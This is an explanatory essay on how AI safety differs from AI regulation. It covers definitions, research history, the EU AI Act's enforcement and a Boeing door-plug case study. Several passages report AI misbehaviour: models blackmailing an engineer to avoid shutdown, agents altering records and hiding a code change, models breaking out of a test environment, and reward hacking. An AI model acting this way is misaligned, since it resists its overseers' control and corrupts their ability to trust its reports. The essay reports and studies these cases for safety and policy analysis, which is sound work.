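# AI Safety and AI Regulation: How They Differ and Why They Are Confused

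## What AI safety and AI regulation each mean

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. AI regulation is the set of binding rules that governments make and enforce for those who build or use such systems. Regulation is one means of pursuing safety, but people also use many others, and governments regulate AI for many reasons besides safety, so neither term obviously includes the other. People disagree about whether making law counts as part of AI safety. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing that "AI safety" has at least three current senses, and that scholars of regulation have never settled whether regulation must involve the state.

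### Three senses of "AI safety"

Engineers use "safety" to mean a property that a bridge or an aircraft has or lacks. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies this meaning to AI. It defines a safe system as one that avoids "causing unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain. The definition is limited to unintended harm because the paper treats deliberate attacks under a separate property, AI security, which is the ability to withstand people who try to steal, poison or manipulate the system. A self-driving car can be safe on ordinary roads but open to a remote hacker, and a medical system can keep its data from thieves but be unsafe because it is biased.

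Not everyone separates the terms this way. Lin and colleagues themselves note that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts malicious use among safety risks. Governments also use "AI security" for risks that AI poses to the nation. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop could not agree on one concise definition of safety. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), their proposals ranged from hard constraints, such as a car that never exceeds the speed limit, to the very general wish that "bad things do not happen".

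The term also names a field of research, but it is hard to say which projects belong to it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a project belongs if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from the development and deployment of AI. They think most researchers would accept this criterion but that many apply a narrower one in practice, treating work on bias or privacy as marginal. One of the definitions they quote, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes AI safety as "an area of machine learning research". A legal scholar who drafts a licensing scheme for AI companies is doing AI safety by the philosophers' criterion but not by the think tank's definition. Even the broader criterion is about research projects, so it includes a scholarly proposal for a law but leaves open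 whether the law itself, once passed, is also AI safety.

AI safety research has changed quickly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts published safety papers by topic. Work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of them in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling, which mostly involves attacking or constraining models, rose from 18% to 60%. Those shares leave almost no room for law or policy, partly because the paper classifies governance under ethics.

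In its third sense, AI safety is a political cause. The Axios journalist Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on that year's US elections, backing candidates of both parties who favour regulation. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups contending over American AI policy, lists "AI Safety" as one of six factions. Gage describes its members as believing that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that the leading developers therefore need binding rules now. In this sense, support for regulation is part of the term's meaning. An engineer who makes models harder to misuse but opposes new AI laws therefore works in the field of AI safety without being part of the political cause.

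Even as a political cause, AI safety has unclear boundaries. Gage complains that a widely used campaign-finance tracker sorts political committees into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", which groups the safety faction with populists who care less about the technology than about who controls it.

### How the term spread

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy writes in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) that he coined the term "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", shortened to "AI Safety", in 2010. The phrase "Safe AI" goes back at least to 1995. The worries behind Yampolskiy's term came in large part from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had asked whether a machine with general intelligence might end human existence.

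The name caught on from about 2015. In January of that year researchers met in Puerto Rico to discuss safe and beneficial AI, a landmark according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), and new organisations followed, among them OpenAI in December 2015 and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016. Also in 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned a philosophical concern into an engineering agenda. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists the five problems:

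- negative side effects, or damage that a system does on the way to its goal
- reward hacking, where a system scores well on the measure of a task without doing the task
- scalable oversight, the supervision of work that people cannot check in full
- safe exploration, or learning by trial without disastrous trials
- robustness to distributional shift, which means coping with conditions unlike those in training

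Passing a law could not solve any of these problems, though it could oblige companies to work on them. In *AI safety*, a quantitative survey of the literature, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found a significant rise in research since 2015, but also "a severe lack of research into concrete policies".

People may have chosen the broad term "AI safety" for tactical reasons. In the essay *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute recalls that people worried about human extinction adopted the term around 2015 to make their concern respectable, by grouping it with problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This is one insider's interpretation of other people's motives, but the essay offers some evidence for it. Some of the same community later popularised "AI existential safety" to recover the narrower meaning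 that the broad term had diluted.

The field has since widened in another direction. Critics objected that its focus on technology pushed the social effects of AI aside. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), safety researchers responded by taking in subjects such as technical AI governance, which develops tools that rule-makers and auditors need. Researchers who entered the field in 2016 could therefore give quite different answers from those who entered in 2026 about whether policy belongs to it.

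### Regulation, and whether companies can regulate themselves

The term "regulation" has a longer scholarly history, and scholars also disagree about its scope. The sociologist Philip Selznick defined it in 1985 as "sustained and focused control exercised by a public agency" over activities that a community values. In 2002, the legal scholar Julia Black defined it without requiring a public agency, as a "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others" that follows set standards or goals and aims at a result the regulator has identified at least broadly. It may involve setting standards, gathering information and modifying behaviour. *What is regulation?* (Koop and Lodge, 2015) treats these as the two most prominent definitions, with a following in several disciplines.

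Black deliberately leaves the state out of her definition of regulation. Private bodies also write rules and check whether members keep them. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, is a standard example. Black argues that scholars who reserve the word "regulation" for governments will struggle to understand such forms of rule or fail to recognise them. Her definition does require intention, so it excludes market forces and social customs, however strongly they shape behaviour.

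Some scholars do not count self-regulation as regulation. The economist Roger Noll treats regulation as one method by which governments control private business. He also wants the regulator to be independent of those it regulates and to have no stake in the outcome, and an industry that polices itself cannot meet that condition.

Koop and Lodge read 101 of the most-cited articles on regulation from six social sciences to see how scholars use the word, and found that only 14% defined it. Of the articles, 96% linked regulation to public regulators and 35% to private ones; 98% linked it to binding standards and 41% to non-binding ones. No article explicitly ruled out private regulators, and most of those that left them out did not address the question. These figures show that scholars think first of a public body that sets binding rules for private firms, monitors compliance and punishes breaches.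 "AI regulation" ordinarily means this too, though how scholars use "regulation" cannot settle what it ought to mean. It is doubtful that an AI company's rules for its own conduct count as regulation even under Black's definition, which concerns the behaviour of others.

AI governance is the broader term and covers all the ways people steer AI, including law. Some of these methods are not binding in themselves. A standard is a written specification of how to do or measure something, and firms may ignore it unless a law or contract requires it. A voluntary commitment is a promise that no law obliges a company to make. Licensing is among the strictest forms of regulation because it forbids an activity until an authority permits it.

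In practice, governments combine these instruments. The European Union's transparency rules require companies to label certain AI-generated content, and a voluntary code of practice is meant to help signatories comply. More than 180 organisations had signed the code, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

### A four-way grid

Since safety is a purpose and regulation an instrument, a given piece of work on AI can involve both, either one, or neither.

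| | Not regulation | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Aims at safety | Interpretability research | A legal duty to test models for dangerous capabilities |
| Has another aim | Making a chatbot answer faster | Copyright rules for AI developers |

Interpretability research is a clear example of AI safety work, and it imposes no rules on anyone. Researchers study the computations inside a model to learn how it turns inputs into outputs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that many in the field doubt that watching a model's behaviour is enough, because a capable model might deceive the people watching.

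A single law can contain both safety rules and rules with other aims. Xinhua reports that the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The same office of the European Commission enforces both sets of duties, so people who hear only that a company has broken the AI Act can't tell whether anyone was in danger.

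The boundary between the rows is less firm than the one between the columns. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count using artists' work as training data without consent among the harms AI safety should cover. Under so broad a definition of harm, copyright rules move up a row, and the bottom row may contain little AI law.

### One test at four stages

A piece of safety work can also become part of regulation. One example is a test of whether a chatbot will give a malicious user working instructions for making a dangerous chemical. The testers first write down a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and means. They then play the attacker, send the chatbot a series of requests, and ask chemists to judge the answers. Tests of this type began as a research method. A company might then adopt this one in its safety framework, a written policy on which risks it tests for and what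 it does when a model crosses a threshold. The company might later agree to let a government institute run the test, and a parliament might eventually make the test compulsory.

| Stage | Who decides that the test takes place | Who checks | If the chatbot gives the instructions | If the company skips the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research method | The researchers | Other researchers, if they take an interest | The researchers may publish the finding | Nothing happens |
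| Company policy | The company's management | Its staff, or outsiders whom it picks | The company follows its own policy, for example by delaying release | The company faces criticism at most |
| Voluntary agreement | The company and the institute together | The institute's staff, on agreed terms | The institute warns the company, which makes the decision | The institute can object or end the agreement |
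| Legal duty | The legislature | A regulator that can demand access | The company must reduce the risk | The regulator can impose a penalty |

The last two columns separate two meanings of "failing a safety test" that people tend to confuse. A model fails when it shows the dangerous capability, while a company fails when it does not test or ignores the result. Research can reveal only the model's failure. Company policies and voluntary agreements add promises about the company's conduct, but the company can rewrite its policy or withdraw from the agreement. It cannot opt out of a legal duty. Licensing would go further and keep the model off the market until the regulator approved it.

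The step from promise to law can be gradual. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

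Regulators need staff to use their legal powers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Days earlier, in July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post.

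The chemical test can stay the same through all four stages, with the same requests, chemists and score. If the researchers who designed it assumed an attacker less skilled than real ones, it will understate the danger, even after a parliament makes it compulsory.

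## The view that AI safety is technical work

Many people regard AI safety as technical work. On their view, a system is safe or unsafe because of how people designed, trained and tested it, and finding out how to make it safe is a job for researchers and engineers. They see law as a separate instrument, which can require a company to use a good safety method or to do something useless. Someone can hold this view and still want strict regulation.

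### How its holders define safety

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set the pattern for this view with their definition in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of real systems, and noted that public discussion often called reducing this risk "AI safety". Near the end of the paper, they listed policy as one of several related subjects, along with privacy, fairness, security, abuse and transparency. They strongly supported research on all of these but treated it as separate from their own.

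In its overview of the field, the Georgetown think tank CSET says more openly that AI safety "focuses on technical solutions". It sorts the problems into three groups. Robustness means that a system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, assurance means that human operators can analyse and understand it, and specification means that it behaves as its designer intended. Although CSET considers them worthy of attention, it leaves out other obstacles to safe deployment, such as training operators and fitting AI into existing networks.

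Lin and colleagues narrow the term further by separating AI safety, which concerns accidental harm, from AI security, which concerns deliberate harm. They explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, which lets Bob detect the damage. But Eve can alter the message on purpose and recalculate the checksum to match. To stop her, Alice needs a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. Safety researchers likewise work on training methods, confidence thresholds and ways of understanding models, while security researchers work on encryption, authentication and the screening of inputs. The two fields affect each other because a successful attack can cause an accident.

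Lin and colleagues hope that distinguishing safety from security will help policymakers write safety rules about testing before release and security rules about responding to incidents. In *For Policy's Sake*, a corporate lawyer who comments on European rules reports that regulators often group the two together, and may then treat adversarial testing purely as a security matter even though its purpose is to protect people.

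### What the work consists of

Amodei and colleagues illustrate their five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot, and they sort accidents by where the design went wrong. The designers may have chosen the wrong objective. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. The designers may instead know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough, since the robot cannot ask the staff about every object it might throw away. Or the objective may be right but the learning process dangerous, as when the robot tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

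Even a modest goal can be very hard to write down. Suppose a robot earns a reward for moving a box and knocks over a vase on the way. Its designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they cannot list everything else it might damage. They could instead penalise all change, with a penalty that grows as the room becomes less like it was at the start. But the robot would then also try to stop other people from changing the room. To avoid this, the penalty could compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" has no obvious meaning for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues discuss several other ideas, all of which they call preliminary.

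Researchers now study systems after release as well. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divides technical safety research into three areas. Risk assessment includes making measurements of AI systems precise and repeatable. Development involves specifying the desired behaviour, designing a system to match it and verifying that it does. Control means monitoring systems in use and intervening when something goes wrong.

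Recent work at the AI company Anthropic illustrates what such research can achieve. In 2025 its researchers placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how the company then changed the training of its Claude models. The website CalcSnippets (2026) collects the company's figures. Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in some scenarios. One change in training lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the training responses to include reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. In a separate comparison, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on a large set of documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of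 the values it wants the model to have. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test.

The comparison between methods is more informative than the perfect score. A developer can suppress blackmail by training a model on prompts very similar to those in the test, but the good behaviour may not carry over to other situations. Later case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog describe different failures in simulated workplaces, where AI agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

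The training would have had the same effect in a country with no AI law. Anthropic found the problem in Claude 4, which it released before the EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect, though those obligations may have given the company another reason to fix it.

### The case for keeping law apart

The argument starts from the claim that a rule cannot make a system safe if nobody knows how to do so. Engineers have formally verified the US aircraft collision avoidance system, which means they proved mathematically that it meets its specification. An aviation authority can demand such a proof because engineers can supply one. Amodei and colleagues observe that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning, and CSET writes that machine learning methods "do not come with safety guarantees". One reason, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*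 (2024), is that traditional software safety methods rely on an explicitly programmed control structure. A model that learns from data has no such structure to inspect. The European policy institute CFG makes the same point in the title of its report *We have no Science of safe AI*.

Lawmakers who ignore these technical problems can end up demanding the impossible. Korzekwa (2023) writes in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that most of the proposals he had read for regulating advanced AI were well thought out in some respects, but many failed to confront the technical realities of creating powerful AI safely. A law that told the makers of cleaning robots to prevent harmful side effects would not show them how to keep a robot from knocking over a vase.

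This part of the argument applies to rules that require safe design, but it is weaker against prohibitions. A legislature can forbid a model's release without knowing how to make the model safe. However, it still depends on researchers who measure what models do to tell which ones to forbid.

Another advantage of technical findings is that people can check them whatever their politics. If a test measures how often a model blackmails an engineer, supporters and opponents of regulation can both rerun it and count the cases. Amodei and colleagues gave a similar reason for setting aside superintelligent machines, writing that extreme scenarios can lead to needlessly speculative and imprecise discussion. One experiment they propose is to build a speech recogniser that reliably flags when its transcription is uncertain, and to test it on noisy recordings and unfamiliar accents. Someone who finds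 talk of human extinction absurd can still judge whether the recogniser works.

What researchers choose to measure is less neutral, and critics can dispute that choice even after checking every number in a study. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay on AI Snake Oil. OpenAI had studied whether language models help people find information about biological threats, and had sensibly compared them with the internet. But an attacker also needs a laboratory and materials, and OpenAI did not test whether AI helps with those. Narayanan and Kapoor add that until recently much of the evidence on such risks came from groups with a small number of funders, all from the effective altruism movement, which gives high priority to preventing catastrophes.

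If a field campaigns for one policy, people who oppose the policy may also stop trusting its research. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models. An opponent's essay, From the New World's *The past and future of AI safety*, describes almost all the groups then working on AI policy as led by "doomers" behind "nonpartisan and official-sounding names". It includes the Center for AI Safety among these groups and calls the Center's leader, Dan Hendrycks, the intellectual force behind the bill. The Center also does technical research, and readers who accept the essay's account have a reason to dismiss that research unread. Leicht argues in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that members of a movement judge its success by specific demands, so changing a demand can feel like betrayal. That would be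 awkward for researchers, who have to change their minds when the evidence changes.

Experiments in other sciences only partly support the worry about trust. Zhang (2023) found the largest effect, in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. The study told half of 4,260 Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020, and told the rest about its new visual design. Among Trump supporters, news of the endorsement reduced trust in the journal's knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and lowered the share who asked for its article on vaccines from 37% to 23%. It also reduced their trust in American scientists in general, though much less, and hardly changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

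Support for a law is a closer parallel to AI safety, and its effects on a scientist's credibility are mixed. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed 2,453 Americans an opinion piece by a fictional scientist, who either gave only information, asked for a law to spread information, or asked for a law that imposed a solution. Calling for compulsory yearly flu shots lowered the scientist's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. Calling for a binding law on severe weather raised it by 0.26 points, and calling for one on marijuana or climate change made no significant difference.

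Protesting seems to reduce scientists' credibility slightly but consistently. In experiments reported in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), Americans rated a climate scientist who attended rallies as slightly less competent than one who gave public lectures, though no less persuasive. Civil disobedience also lowered trust in the scientist's field. However, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people, found that in most countries most people want scientists to engage more in policymaking.

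None of these studies concerned AI. If their results carry over, safety researchers have good reason to stay out of party politics and a weaker reason to stay out of policy. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, written from inside the field, makes a similar recommendation. It says that people who ask governments to regulate computing power cannot avoid politics, but they can keep quiet about immigration and the Middle East. This advice assumes that asking governments for things is part of AI safety, which people who hold the technical view deny.

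### Harm that depends on use

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that one usually cannot tell whether a model is safe by examining the model alone. Their example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email is an ordinary message, perhaps about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. The same is largely true of biological weapons, because most of an attacker's questions would be about synthetic biology in general. Even a model that never produced a false statement could help propagandists, who could use it to summarise true news stories and then add the misleading context themselves.

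They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They allow exceptions, notably sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also think their argument applies less strongly to accidents, the subject of the 2016 paper. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* goes further, arguing that users and developers can misuse every technical advance in safety. For example, a model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful to a fraudster.

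Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures suit the model and others suit the system or its use, and that choosing between them takes skill. Defenders of the technical view can add that building an email scanner is also engineering. Safety engineers in other industries have long taken context into account. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that these engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. People working on frontier models, by contrast, typically consider dangers apart from any specific use. Narayanan and Kapoor thus have a strong case against testing only models, but most of what they recommend instead is still technical work.

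The phisher remains a difficulty for the technical view because he does not fit the definitions that Lin and colleagues propose. He intends the harm, so it is not a safety failure, and he attacks no part of the AI system, so it is hardly a security failure either. A second difficulty is that someone has to pay for the scanners, and the public increasingly has to doubt what it sees online. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers have a moral duty to bear some of these burdens but that the law has no tool to make them. Engineers can build the defences, but they can't settle who should bear the burdens. A defender of the technical view can accept this and say that dividing them fairly is a task for law rather than part of safety.

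### Work the definition leaves out

The technical definition also fits badly with what safety researchers do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that a definition confined to engineering excludes licensing proposals, theoretical arguments about why capable machines might harm people, and estimates of that risk. Technical researchers have also widened their own lists of safety problems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* cites a 2022 survey in which Hendrycks and colleagues name four unsolved problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. The last concerns the wider setting in which people use a system, including cyberattacks that AI makes worse. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes research on how economic and security infrastructure can adapt to AI.

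Defenders can fairly count much of this work as technical. Safety engineers in any industry identify hazards and estimate how likely each one is, so threat analysis is ordinary engineering. Protecting a power grid from hackers who use AI is engineering too. Licensing proposals are harder to count as technical, and the best reply is that one person can do two jobs. A structural engineer who helps draft a building code applies engineering knowledge to the law, but most people wouldn't call the code itself engineering. Similarly, a safety researcher who designs a licensing scheme applies technical knowledge to regulation, but the scheme itself is not technical work.

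That reply is consistent, but many in the field already use the term more broadly, so the technical view becomes advice about how people should use it. The boundary of AI safety has also moved before. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed transparency, the study of what complicated models are doing, alongside policy as a neighbouring subject. Transparency, now called interpretability, is a central part of AI safety today. It could be included without changing the technical definition because it had always been research on the systems themselves, but including policy would mean giving that definition up.

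## The view that AI safety includes governance and law

Others would give up the technical definition because they think the purpose of AI safety is to prevent harm. On this view, anything that prevents harm belongs to AI safety, including inspections, licences and laws. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about cars, and from AUC, a common score for a model's performance. Nader argued that carmakers and the rest of society shared responsibility for crashes, which the car industry had presented as isolated incidents caused mainly by reckless drivers. A well-designed seat belt can save lives only if the manufacturer installs it.

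Philosophers have reached the broad view by asking what holds the research field together, and safety engineers have reached it by studying accidents.

### A definition based on purpose

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whatever the size of the harm or the method used. They call this criterion the Safety Conception and defend it against two narrower definitions.

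According to the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause. The AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss their work, describes its purpose this way. According to the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, and a project counts as AI safety to the extent that it uses that discipline's methods.

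Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose between definitions by asking which concept of AI safety would be best to have, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. They say a good definition should explain why the recognised research programmes form a single field. It should also help reduce harm, because the boundaries of a field influence which projects get priority and which experts governments consult.

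They argue that both rivals fail the test of unity. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because of the text it was trained on. Under the Catastrophic Conception, an experiment on such a model counts as safety research only if its findings will carry over to more dangerous systems. Two papers could therefore report similar experiments, and only the one whose authors claimed this would qualify. The Engineering Conception fails the same test because it leaves out theoretical work and policy proposals. They think a definition broader than their own would also fail, because it would include projects with no common purpose.

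To test which definition is most useful, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. The community that follows the Safety Conception ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The other two rank projects the same way, but one considers only projects about catastrophes and the other only projects that use engineering methods. Since either restriction rules out some useful work, Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the unrestricted community to prevent the most harm. They add that a narrow definition would let companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

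This second argument is weaker than the first. It assumes that the broad community can judge every project on its merits, which funders and reviewers often cannot do. A specialist in training methods may be a poor judge of a licensing scheme, and a narrower field whose members can check one another's work might prevent more harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the related worry that catastrophes would get less attention, and reply that work on catastrophes would get whatever priority it deserved. They also suspect that it deserves no special priority, which will not reassure people who think the danger is great.

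### Safety as a property of the whole system

One argument for this view comes from system safety, an engineering discipline that studies accidents in aircraft, nuclear plants and other complex systems. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies to AI seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the discipline. Leveson argues that an accident can happen even when every component works as specified, because the components can interact in dangerous ways. Safety is therefore a property of the whole system, which includes the operators, the managers and the institutions around them.

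A reliable component is therefore neither enough nor always necessary for safety. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives an example of each. A facial recognition program that reliably identifies people can be used to persecute a minority. Weather models make mistakes, but flights remain safe because crews receive live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

System safety engineers begin by listing hazards, the states of a system that would lead to an accident under the worst conditions. They turn each hazard into a constraint on how people may design or operate the system. They make someone responsible for enforcing each constraint, and set up audits, accident investigations and reporting systems to reveal when a constraint is failing. A designer controls only some of the conditions that lead to accidents, so managers and regulators must enforce some of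 the constraints. Leveson calls this arrangement the safety control structure. Law is one control within it, alongside physical barriers and staff training.

A technical constraint and a rule can serve the same purpose, as Dobbe's account of a fatal 2016 crash in Florida shows. A Tesla in "Autopilot" mode drove into a truck crossing the highway. Investigators found that the car's automated system could not identify the truck, and that its design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. As one remedy, Dobbe suggests limiting the vision system to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard. Tesla could enforce that limit with software that switches the feature off in all other situations, or a government could forbid its use in them.

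The case for controls from outside the company rests on incentives. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen found that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially when managers are under pressure to cut costs. Kroll and colleagues accept that companies sometimes restrain themselves. At many large internet companies, managers agree in advance on how much downtime they will tolerate, and delay new features once a service exceeds the limit. This arrangement lasts because outages damage the company's reputation. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety conflicts with a company's interests in both the short and the long term, "the binding must come from external forces like regulation". How often that happens in AI depends partly on how well developers have kept their voluntary commitments.

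### An aviation example

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries. The four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 to repair some rivets but had not completed the required documents. None of the technicians who specialised in the task was working when somebody closed the plug again, and nobody inspected the result because there were no documents.

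The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the door plug blowout. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* explains that the board is independent of the transport department, so it has no conflict of interest when it examines how well regulators do their jobs. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) names Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers as the probable cause. The board also found that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had not made Boeing fix a recurring problem with how its workers removed parts, and that Boeing's voluntary safety management system was inadequate and lacked formal FAA oversight.

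The NTSB cannot make anyone act on such findings. Recipients may decline its recommendations, although according to the FAA they must formally reply and give their reasons.

The FAA can give orders. According to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024), the agency grounded 171 aircraft the day after the accident, stopped Boeing from expanding production, audited the factory and gave the company 90 days to produce a plan to correct its faults. The FAA (2025) later proposed fines of $3.1 million, the most the law allowed. The violations included a Boeing employee urging a safety official in the company's own certification unit to approve an aircraft that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. Boeing paid in full in January 2026, according to AVweb's *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*.

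The FAA could demand better training, clearer instructions and closer supervision of suppliers to make Boeing's aircraft safer, but only Boeing could provide them. The FAA relaxed its controls as it became satisfied with the results. It raised the monthly production limit for the 737 MAX from 38 to 42 in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025) and to 47 by the following summer. In July 2026 it decided to let Boeing resume certifying all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft as airworthy. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that company and government inspectors had alternated weeks doing the checks and had reached similar findings.

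The accident supports the engineers' main claim well, since everyone knew how to secure a door plug and the organisation still failed to do it. It is less encouraging about law, because the FAA had strong powers before the accident and used them badly. Leveson's approach can account for this, since a regulator is part of the system and can fail like any other part. The NTSB investigated the FAA in this way.

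The comparison with aviation is weaker where AI developers do not yet know how to build a system safely. Aircraft engineers also know what hazards to look for because an aircraft has a definite job, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Dobbe therefore calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that many safety-critical settings should use simpler systems instead. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also point out that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for the harms that autonomous AI agents might cause.

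Supporters of the broad view also disagree about which risks to worry about. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of existential risk from hypothetical future systems as a distraction from accidents in real ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI safety to study both.

### Research that rules depend on

A government that bans the export of advanced chips to certain countries needs a way to locate the chips to enforce the ban, which is a problem for hardware engineers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) calls this type of work technical AI governance and defines it as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI".

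Such research can show that a rule is needed. For example, researchers who follow advances in video generation can better predict the risk from deepfakes. It can also help officials choose between policies, such as requiring companies to register a model or to disclose facts about it. Finally, it can make a rule enforceable. If researchers could evaluate a model thoroughly without seeing its internal workings, outside auditors could check more companies against a safety requirement.

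Reuel and colleagues sort the open problems by six capacities that governance needs. The last column of the table below lists rules that could draw on research into these problems.

| Capacity | Example of an open problem | Rule that could use a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating models reliably | A duty to test for dangerous capabilities |
| Access | Letting outsiders study data without exposing private information | A right of inspection for auditors |
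| Verification | Checking what data a developer used in training | A copyright rule |
| Security | Preventing the theft of models | A duty to protect the most capable models |
| Operationalisation | Translating a legal aim into technical requirements | Any rule in general terms |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Assessing environmental impacts | A duty to report energy use |

Lawmakers sometimes act before researchers have solved the problem. Several governments have taken up watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated content so that a detector can recognise it. Reuel and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current methods can do what policymakers want or will still work as AI improves.

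Technical AI governance can be classed as both safety and governance. Reuel and colleagues place it within governance and distinguish it from AI safety because it does not aim to make systems safer directly. They exclude work that does, such as training a model to behave more reliably, unless it also supports governance. The Safety Conception classifies work by its ultimate purpose, so a tool for enforcing a safety rule is a product of safety research. A program that checks training data could then be safety work when an inspector uses it to look for bomb-making instructions, but not when a developer uses the same code to look for duplicates that waste computing time. The technical view also has difficulty classifying such a program, because only an engineer could write it but its whole purpose may be to make a law work.

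These tools can also cause harm. Reuel and colleagues warn that hardware for monitoring the largest AI projects might let governments spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate purposes. Engineers cannot decide how much monitoring is acceptable just by building a better monitor.

### Limits on use where guarantees are missing

New York University professors Dhar and Sedoc (October 2026) argue in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* that it is practically impossible to get hard guarantees from today's AI systems. They therefore want governments and companies to set limits on each use.

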